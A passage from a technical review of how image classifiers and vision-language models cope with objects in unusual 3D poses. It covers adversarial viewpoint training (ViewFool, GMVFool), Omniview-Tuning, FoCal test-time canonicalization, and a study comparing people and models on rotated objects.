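Failing poses found by search or random sampling can also serve as training images. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, the oldest classifier in their study. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. They kept 50 for checking and added the other 1,300 to ImageNet's photographs. They then trained AlexNet on the combined set and tested it on a million new random poses per object.

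### Learning an object or learning a pose

The median error on the 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven 3D models that were not in the training set, each from the same category as one of the 30, the median error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 56.5%, which is normal for AlexNet, so the extra training did no obvious harm.

The retrained network recognised the same objects in new poses, so it had not just memorised its training pictures. But most of what it learned applied only to those particular 3D models. If the training set contains only one 3D school bus, the network cannot separate the features all school buses share from those specific to that bus, such as the exact lettering on its side.

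The choice of labels made this worse. The team put the failing renders into 30 new categories instead of adding them to "school bus", "minivan" and so on, and counted either the old or the new label as correct. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could have used the grey background to separate the new categories from the 1,000 old ones. Because overturned buses and photographs of upright buses had different labels, the network also never had to learn to connect the two. Using the background to narrow the choice to the 30 new categories and then picking one at random would give 3.3% accuracy. The 10.8% accuracy on held-out objects is only a little better.

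The experiment therefore shows only that one 3D model per category is too few for training on unusual poses to work. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that many more 3D models would help, but they didn't have enough good ones to test this.

### Adversarial training with nine objects per category

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, had more objects to work with. They built a collection called IM3D, with ten synthetic 3D objects in each of 100 ImageNet categories. They trained on nine objects per category and kept the tenth for testing. The training alternates between finding bad viewpoints and teaching the network to handle them:

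$$\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\, L\big(f_W(R(v)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\,H(p_i)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is ViewFool's objective for object i, whose distribution of viewpoints is p_i. The outer step then changes the weights W of the classifier f_W to lower the loss on views drawn from those distributions.

ViewFool describes the bad viewpoints with a single bell curve (a Gaussian), which suits an object with one bad region. But a chair might confuse a network both from above and from behind, and a network trained on only one of these regions could still fail in the other. Ruan and colleagues' search, GMVFool, therefore uses a weighted mixture of K bell curves:

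$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}(u;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

The program adjusts each curve's centre μ_k, spread σ_k and weight ω_k. The team used K = 15 curves for training.

Running a new search for every object at every training step would take too long, so after a full search at the start, the program updates the distribution for only one randomly chosen object per category in each of the 60 rounds of training. It also uses a faster type of NeRF. In an extended version of the work, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that the search takes 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool.

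Different sofas had confused ResNet-50 from similar angles, so in half of the draws an object takes its viewpoint from the distribution of another object in its category. This keeps the views varied late in training, when each object's own distribution tends to narrow. The program mixes the renders with ordinary ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.

| Extra training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
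|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Renders from usual views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Bad views found by ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Bad views found by GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

*Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs from the 100 categories, and on held-out 3D objects seen from bad viewpoints that GMVFool found.*

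Accuracy on bad viewpoints rose by more than 50 points for both networks, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Much of the gain did not require searching for bad views. Training on renders from usual views added 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for ViT-B/16, probably because the networks got used to rendered images. Training on random views achieved about half of the total gain for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16, and searching supplied the rest. Using 15 bell curves instead of one added only about a point in this test, and 3 to 5 points on viewpoints that ViewFool had found.

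The held-out results are far better than the 10.8% from the AlexNet experiment, even though the test viewpoints were chosen to be difficult. The later test was easier in other ways, with 100 categories instead of 1,000 and ViewFool's narrower range of angles and distances. The networks were also newer. Having nine examples per category and giving renders and photographs the same label probably also helped a lot. Separating these causes would require varying the number of objects per category while keeping everything else fixed.

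### Smaller gains on photographs

The improvement on renders carried over only weakly to photographs. On Objectron, a collection of videos of real objects, the retrained ResNet-50 gained between 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 for cameras. It gained 1.5 points on ObjectNet and 1.4 on CO3D. The main exception was MIRO, a set of 120 objects photographed from all around, where accuracy rose from 57.41% to 65.86%. Adding renders from random views raised it by only 1.4 points. The retraining may therefore help mainly when photographs show unusual views, which most in CO3D do not.

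Ruan and colleagues also published a benchmark, ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 images of the 1,000 IM3D objects from viewpoints that GMVFool had found by attacking ViT-B/16. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers scored 29.37%, while a retrained ViT-B/16 scored 75.49%. This comparison favors the retrained network because 900 of the objects were in its training set. Even with that advantage, five retrained convolutional networks reached only 27 to 36%, according to the extended version. One of them, Inception-v3, rose from 11.33% to 35.68%.

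The extended version also tests fragility near an ordinary view. The team shifted the camera slightly at random 1,000 times and estimated the probability p that the network gave its most common answer. A theorem then guarantees that the averaged answer stays the same for any change of viewpoint smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ = 0.1 is the size of the random shifts and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is 0.93, for example, r is about 0.15. A radius of 0.1 allows the camera to move 18° around the object, or to turn by 3° or 7° about the other two axes. Retraining raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, and the share of objects with a certified correct answer from 41% to 77%. The guarantee covers an average over many nearby views, so the network could still be wrong on a single picture.

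### Tuning vision-language models for viewpoint

Large models trained on image-caption pairs are more accurate on ordinary views, but they also lose accuracy on unusual ones. BLIP-2 with its largest image network labelled 83.76% of IM3D's general views correctly, but only 57.92% of the images in ImageNet-V+. Retraining such models with a search for failing poses would take a lot of computing time, since ResNet-50 alone took about 400 hours of graphics-card time for 1,000 objects.

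*Omniview-Tuning*, by some of the same researchers, avoids the search by using a fixed set of views. The training set has 4.6 million image-caption pairs showing about 100,000 objects. About 24,500 of the objects are 3D models, each rendered from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere, and the rest are real objects in video frames. The captions were generated by an existing model that often misidentified objects in odd views, so the researchers included the correct category in its instructions.

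The method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each image. Views of one object should have similar embeddings, so the training reduces

$$L_{\text{match}} + \lambda \max_{|O|=5} \sum_{j\in O} d(z_j,\,z_C)$$

L_match is the usual loss for matching images with captions. The second term applies to the five views whose embeddings z_j lie farthest from the object's central embedding z_C, and training pulls those embeddings towards z_C. (The full formula also includes a margin.) The other views stay roughly where they are, which limits the damage to what the model has already learned. Most of the original weights also stay fixed. For the largest CLIP-type model, the method trains only 11.8 million of 428 million parameters.

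Accuracy on ImageNet-V+ rose by 9 to 22 points across seven models. This may overstate the benefit, because the training set includes IM3D renders and ImageNet-V+ shows the same objects. OOD-CV's photographs of unusual poses are a better check, and on them six of the seven models gained 4 to 8 points. The real video frames in the training set may explain why these gains are larger than most from the earlier retraining. The largest MetaCLIP model, which was the most accurate on these photographs before tuning, lost 1.9 points.

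The tuning also lowered accuracy on some other image sets. For the smallest OpenCLIP model, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. The largest OpenCLIP model lost 3 to 5 points on the same tests. Accuracy on ImageNet itself mostly rose, but the tuning had used ImageNet's training photographs.

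The researchers also put a tuned CLIP into LLaVA-13b, a model that describes images. The share of descriptions that named the object closely enough rose from 28.4% to 36.2% on ImageNet-V+, but stayed at 58.6% on OOD-CV's unusual poses.

### Replacing the view instead of the network

All of these methods change the network. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, leave it alone and change the picture. Their program, FoCal, generates alternative versions of the input, scores how typical each one looks, and gives the most typical version to the classifier. The score is called an energy, and lower values mean a more typical image:

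$$E(x) = \gamma_1\Big[\alpha\,\operatorname*{mean}_c s_c(x) - \beta\,\max_c s_c(x)\Big] + \gamma_2\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

The first part comes from CLIP. For each category c, s_c measures how well the image matches the category's name. The energy is low when one category stands out from the rest. With the paper's settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a view with an average match of 0.12 and a best match of 0.30 has an energy of −0.03. A view with the same average but a best match of 0.20 has an energy of +0.02, so FoCal would favor the first view.

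The second part uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise ε to the image, giving x_t, and measures how far the generator's estimate of the noise, ε̂, is from ε. The error tends to be smaller for images that resemble the generator's training pictures. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of the two parts.

Neither part measures whether the label is right, so a generated view that looks like a typical bench gets a low energy even if the original object was a chair.

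When a change can be undone exactly, the method is mathematically guaranteed to give the same label whichever version of the image it starts with. For example, turning a photograph in steps of 45° produces the same eight versions from any of them, apart from lost corners, so the version with the lowest energy is always the same. A change of 3D view can't be undone exactly, because a picture of a bus's underside doesn't show the paint on its roof. Starting from another side would therefore produce different candidates. Singhal and colleagues describe the result for 3D views as approximate and say it works in some of the easier cases.

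### Where FoCal's alternative views come from

In both of the main 3D tests, a generative model called TRELLIS builds a complete 3D object from the single input picture. The program then renders alternative views of that object, from 60 directions for Objaverse-LVIS, the labelled part of Objaverse, and from 12 for CO3D. CO3D's videos contain real frames of the object's other sides, but FoCal does not use them as candidates.

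For Objaverse-LVIS, the team rendered each object from 36 viewpoints and ranked the views by the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The classifier was a version of CLIP adapted to objects without backgrounds. On the worst-ranked views, FoCal raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%, while choosing one of the 60 generated views at random raised it to 56.2%. Part of the improvement is expected, since almost any other view should do better than one selected for being the worst. The energy score made more difference over the whole range of difficulty, where FoCal averaged 79.5% and a random generated view averaged 67.8%.

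The selection of objects was also favourable. To remove confusing labels such as "orange" and "mandarin orange", the team dropped every object that the classifier recognised in fewer than 10% of its renders or for which no label clearly dominated. This left 14,789 of about 46,000.

For CO3D, the team chose videos in which the classifier was confident and correct on at least one frame, then picked a frame on which it gave the correct label a low probability.

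| Image given to the classifier | Probability below 0.3 | Probability below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.71% | 28.5% |
| Frame rotated at random within the picture | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| Generated view from one fixed direction | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| View chosen by FoCal | 49.5% | 55.3% |

*Accuracy on CO3D frames selected because the classifier gave the correct label a low probability.*

FoCal gained 43.8 and 26.8 points, but rotating the frame at random, which shows no new side of the object, gained 33 and 18 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from selecting frames on which the classifier had just failed. Choosing the view by energy added only 2 to 4 points over always using the same generated direction. Testing on randomly selected frames, including those the classifier got right, would better estimate the benefit in use.

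FoCal's test on rotated ImageNet photographs avoids this problem because the team did not select for failures. CLIP's accuracy on randomly rotated photographs rose from 67.0% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on upright ones fell from 77.1% to 75.2%. ResNet-50 gained 13.4 points on rotated photographs and lost 8.9 on upright ones. On these figures, applying FoCal to every image would raise CLIP's overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the images were randomly rotated. For ResNet-50, the share would have to be more than about two-fifths.

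FoCal took 13.3 seconds per 3D input on a professional graphics card, and building the 3D object took 45% of that time. Singhal and colleagues suggest running FoCal only when an image looks unusual, which would reduce the average time and the damage to results on ordinary views. In a preliminary test with flat rotations, they could tell with 95% accuracy whether a picture was upright by comparing its energy with that of copies rotated in quarter turns.

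The team also tried FoCal's score on a camera moving freely through eight virtual scenes reconstructed in 3D. The alternative views came from the captured scene instead of a model that generates an object's hidden sides. The program adjusted the camera's three coordinates and three angles to lower the energy. It usually settled on an upright view of a prominent object, though it sometimes failed. A search took about four minutes. A robot that can walk around an object could use such a search to gather information missing from the first picture, whereas a generated view can only add plausible details.

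## People and vision-language models on the same rotated objects

Researchers who try to fix these failures assume that a network should recognise an object in an odd pose, presumably because people can. Ollikka and colleagues tested that assumption in a study posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025. They gave people, vision networks and vision-language models the same renders with the same two answer choices.

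### How the test worked

The team chose 51 ImageNet categories and found one 3D model for each. They left out objects that look the same from every side, such as a ball, and objects with no clear upright position, such as a pen. They also kept only objects that the larger Noisy Student network, the most accurate in ObjectPose, labeled correctly when the objects were upright. Ollikka and colleagues call this network EfficientNet, after its design.

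They rendered each object without a background in 180 random rotations and ran the renders through EfficientNet. For each object they kept one rotated pose that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it labelled incorrectly. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and labelled correctly, and 45 rotated and labelled incorrectly.

Each image came with the correct label and one wrong label. If EfficientNet had misclassified the image, the wrong label was its incorrect prediction. Otherwise it was usually EfficientNet's second-ranked label, unless that label was too similar to the correct one for a non-specialist to tell apart, as with "golden retriever" and "labrador".

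Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt the brain's processing of the image, and the two labels appeared after it. In a later round, the same people saw the same images again with the labels alongside and no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer. Nobody saw the same object in two poses, so seeing an upright violin could not help anyone recognise a rotated one.

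The five vision networks, including SWAG, were among the most robust in ObjectPose. Each network's answer was the higher-scoring of the two labels. Most of the vision-language models received the image and a written question with the labels as options A and B.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
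| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

*Accuracy when choosing between two labels. Random guessing would score 50%.*

Rotation had no measurable effect on people's accuracy when they had unlimited time, but the vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. The best of the five networks, SWAG, scored 70.1% on rotated objects. The artificial look of the images does not explain the drop, because the networks scored between 91% and 100% on renders turned by up to 10° from upright.

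The 50% floor makes these differences look smaller than they are. If a viewer recognises a share k of the images and guesses at random on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

By this formula, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 ms and 40% at 40 ms. The networks' 67.1% corresponds to only 34%. The formula fits the networks less well because their wrong option was one that a similar network had scored highly, so their choices were not simply random when they were uncertain.

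### Why people need time

At 150 ms, people were as accurate on upright objects as with unlimited time, but about 10 points worse on rotated ones. At 40 ms, they lost 8 points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones. People evidently need very little time to recognize objects in canonical views and more time for unusual views.

This agrees with older work in psychology. According to Ollikka and colleagues, Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the time people take to name a sketch of an everyday object grows in proportion to how far the sketch is turned from upright. People normally take longer to recognise an object in an unusual pose but are no less accurate. They start making errors when a mask cuts that time short.

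The brain may use the extra time to gather enough evidence from a noisy signal, or to send feedback within the visual system. For roughly the first 80 ms, signals travel mostly in one direction, from the eye to higher visual areas. After that, signals also flow back to earlier areas, and a mask appears to disrupt this feedback. Exchanges with other parts of the brain, such as those that direct eye movements, probably begin only after 150 ms or more, which would be too late to explain why people did so much better at 150 ms than at 40 ms.

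The vision networks in the test cannot spend extra time on a difficult image, because every image passes once through the same layers. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that feedback connections could make networks more robust to unusual poses, but they knew of no work that had tried this. The Gemini results suggest that models can recognize objects in unusual poses without written reasoning, at least, since the prompt limited their answers to one or two words.

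The objects that people missed at 40 ms often had their long axis pointing towards the viewer, as with a corkscrew or a violin seen end-on. Others were turned so that the part that identifies them, such as the face of a watch, was hidden. A few, including a parachute, were rotated only within the picture plane. The study did not vary the angle systematically, so it cannot show whether a quarter turn is also hardest for people, as it was for the networks in ObjectPose.

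Viewing time also affects claims that networks have caught up with people. A 2021 comparison found that networks were approaching human performance on distorted images, but people saw each image for only 200 ms. A similar limit on rotated objects would have hidden part of people's advantage.

### The vision-language models of 2024

The seven vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, differed far more on rotated objects than on upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash made only about two errors on the 96 rotated images, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. With so few images, GPT-4o's score has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the order of GPT-4o, SigLIP and the older GPT-4 is uncertain. Gemini's lead over them is too large to be due to chance.

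The team counted any answer outside the two options as wrong, which could push a model's accuracy below 50%. When Gemini returned a safety error instead of an answer, they left that image out. Swapping options A and B made no difference. On the poses that EfficientNet had got wrong, rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%, a change of one or two images each.

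Ollikka and colleagues offer three possible explanations for Gemini's performance:

- **Checking the labels against the image.** Someone who cannot identify a rotated stretcher may recognise it on seeing the options "stretcher" and "matchstick". A vision-language model that receives the labels with the image might do something similar.
- **Training data.** Gemini may have trained on more images, or on more images of rotated objects.
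- **Contamination.** The 3D models were available online, so pictures of these very objects could have been in Gemini's training data.

The study cannot tell which explanation is right because Google has published too little about how it built the models. GPT-4o and the Claude models received the labels in the same way but scored lower, which is evidence against the first explanation for Gemini's lead. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, only measures how well each label matches the image and cannot reconsider, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o. Testing the models on new, unpublished objects would show whether contamination mattered.

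### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

The five vision networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Because both rates are known, they provide real evidence that failures transfer between networks, unlike the 99.9% error rate reported for AlexNet in 2018. People showed no significant gap between the two groups, with or without a time limit. The gap was 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less than 5 for both Gemini models.

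The choice of wrong labels probably accounts for part of the networks' 26-point gap. When EfficientNet misclassified a canoe, a bow tie and a combination lock, the wrong options were "toaster", "hammerhead shark" and "airship", respectively. A network with similar training may be misled by the same resemblance, while a person who glimpses something long and narrow can rule out a toaster. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the wrong option was a label it had already ranked below the correct one. Drawing the wrong labels at random would separate the effect of difficult poses from the effect of labels that networks are especially likely to confuse.

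To compare errors image by image, the team used a measure called error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. It asks whether two viewers are right and wrong on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce. If the viewers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

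The first term covers images that both get right, and the second covers images that both get wrong. If c_obs is the agreement actually observed, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means the viewers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

For example, suppose network A is right on 70 of 100 images and network B on 60. If both are right on 50 and both wrong on 20, they agree on 70, so c_obs is 0.70. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two viewers who are each right 99% of the time agree on about 98% of images even if their errors are unrelated, in which case their kappa is zero.

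Ollikka and colleagues compared the five vision networks with one another and with people who saw the images for 40 ms. Each person saw only a third of the rotated images, so the team combined people in groups of three to cover the full set. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors. However, the statistical test treated all 30 pairs as independent, although they came from only five networks and four groups of people, so the published p-value of 0.0004 overstates the certainty of the result.

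#### The effect of guessing on kappa

Kappa between people and networks can be low even if they find the same images difficult. At 40 ms, people apparently guessed on many images, and whether a guess is right is luck. Suppose two people recognise exactly the same 40% of the images and guess on the other 60%, getting half of those right. Each is then right on 70% of the images. They agree on the 40% they both recognise and on half of the rest, or 70% in total, while unrelated errors would give 58% agreement. Their kappa is therefore only (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.29.

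A human–network kappa needs a human–human kappa for comparison. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for distorted images, such as blurred or low-contrast ones. Brief viewing can lower agreement among people too. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a test with questions about images, a person's kappa with the other participants was 0.51 to 0.63 with longer viewing and 0.37 to 0.39 with brief viewing. Ollikka and colleagues also found that people's errors were less predictable than networks' errors, as would be expected if people were guessing.

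Kappa is also imprecise for small sets of images. With 96 images, the 0.35 in the example above would have a margin of error of about 0.2. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated an earlier comparison on distorted images and found that the ranges for individual models overlapped too much to rank them, though people still clearly agreed more with one another than with the models.

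The kappa analysis left out the vision-language models, so it does not show whether Gemini's rare errors resemble people's. On distorted images, Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models matched people's errors more consistently than other networks did, though none matched them nearly as well as people matched one another.

#### Overall shape and small details

Ollikka and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the results for individual images. The networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, but most people chose correctly even when they saw it for only 40 ms. Many people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline and colour, while the networks got it right, perhaps from the pattern on its body.

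The team concluded that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details, but they based this on interpreting a few examples after the fact. They acknowledge that a proper test would change the surface texture of the 3D models without changing their shape.

### Was the comparison fair to the networks?

Almost half of the rotated images were in the test because a network had failed on them. A set chosen from people's errors would presumably have made people look worse. Ollikka and colleagues reply that people also did better on the other half, the poses that EfficientNet got right. People scored close to 100% on these, and the best of the five networks, SWAG, scored 82%. If anything, this half favours networks, because a network had already classified every image in it correctly.

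They also argue that the selection was hardly adversarial, because EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses anyway. That figure, really Abbas and Deny's accuracy drop, is probably a little low as a failure rate, but it allows a rough correction. If 14.5% of random poses resemble the failed group and the rest resemble the other group, the five networks' average accuracy on random poses would be about

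$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

A failure rate of 20% would give 75%. The selection therefore explains perhaps 8 or 9 points of the networks' 32-point loss, and a large gap between the networks and people remains.

Choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so the format raises every score, including those on upright objects. It cannot explain why the networks' accuracy fell when the objects were rotated, because it was the same for both kinds of pose. But it may give people and vision-language models an advantage. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that they can reconsider an image in light of the two labels, while an ordinary vision network computes the same 1,000 scores whichever labels are offered.

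GPT-4o scored lower on MM3DTBench without answer options, which suggests that a high score with options does not show that a viewer could name the object unaided. People's 98.9% would probably have been lower without options too, and they had already seen every image once in the timed round. That figure also does not apply to the random renders of 2018, which included tiny and cropped objects.

### Newer models and different tasks

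No published test appears to measure how well the leading models of 2025 and 2026 name 3D objects in controlled unusual poses. The closest later evidence is in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), which describes a few photographs that Google's open model Gemma 3 misread after flat rotation. Gemma 3 correctly described a herder standing in front of horses, but when the photograph was rotated 270°, it described a grieving man in front of a corral of sheep. These examples show that such errors still occur, but they don't measure how often.

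Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) included a naming test in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, using line drawings that a program had rotated, shifted, resized or skewed. They suggest that these changes made naming harder. But the models were all from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and changing a flat drawing in these ways does not show a new side of the object.

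Most recent studies of rotation test something other than naming objects. *RotBench* (2025), for example, tests whether models can identify how far a photograph has been turned. The commercial models nearly always recognised when a photograph was upright, and most did well on upside-down ones, but all had difficulty distinguishing 90° from 270°. This differs from the weakness at 90° in ObjectPose, because a model can confuse clockwise with anticlockwise and still identify the truck in the picture.

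*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models could usually tell whether an object had turned, averaging 84.2% accuracy. When the models had to compare the turn with a 90° threshold, they scored 37.1%, barely above the chance level of 33.3%, while people scored 93.3%. Commercial models did better but had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

Models' orientation judgements have improved quickly in at least one setting. *VISTA* (2026) asked models to find the front and top of 3D household appliances and their parts. GPT-5.4 identified the front in 92.65% of 68 cases, and GPT-4o in 55.88%. Newer models have probably also improved at naming rotated objects, but this result doesn't measure that.

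Matching views is a separate task because it doesn't require naming the object. In 2024, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues built MOCHI, a benchmark in which viewers see three images from random viewpoints and pick the one that shows a different object. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that VGGT, a network that processes several views of a scene together, matched people's accuracy on MOCHI, while standard image networks did much worse. VGGT's confidence also correlated with people's errors and reaction times.

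A model that matches objects well across views may not name them well, because it can compare two pictures by their visible parts without identifying what either shows. The three models Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested matched objects well across views, including foreshortened ones, but a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 62.5% at naming Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects.

Repeating the two-choice test on current models would be easy, since Ollikka and colleagues released their code and images. But newer models may have trained on those images, and Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored near the maximum. A more informative test would use unpublished 3D models and ask both people and vision-language models to name the objects without giving them options.
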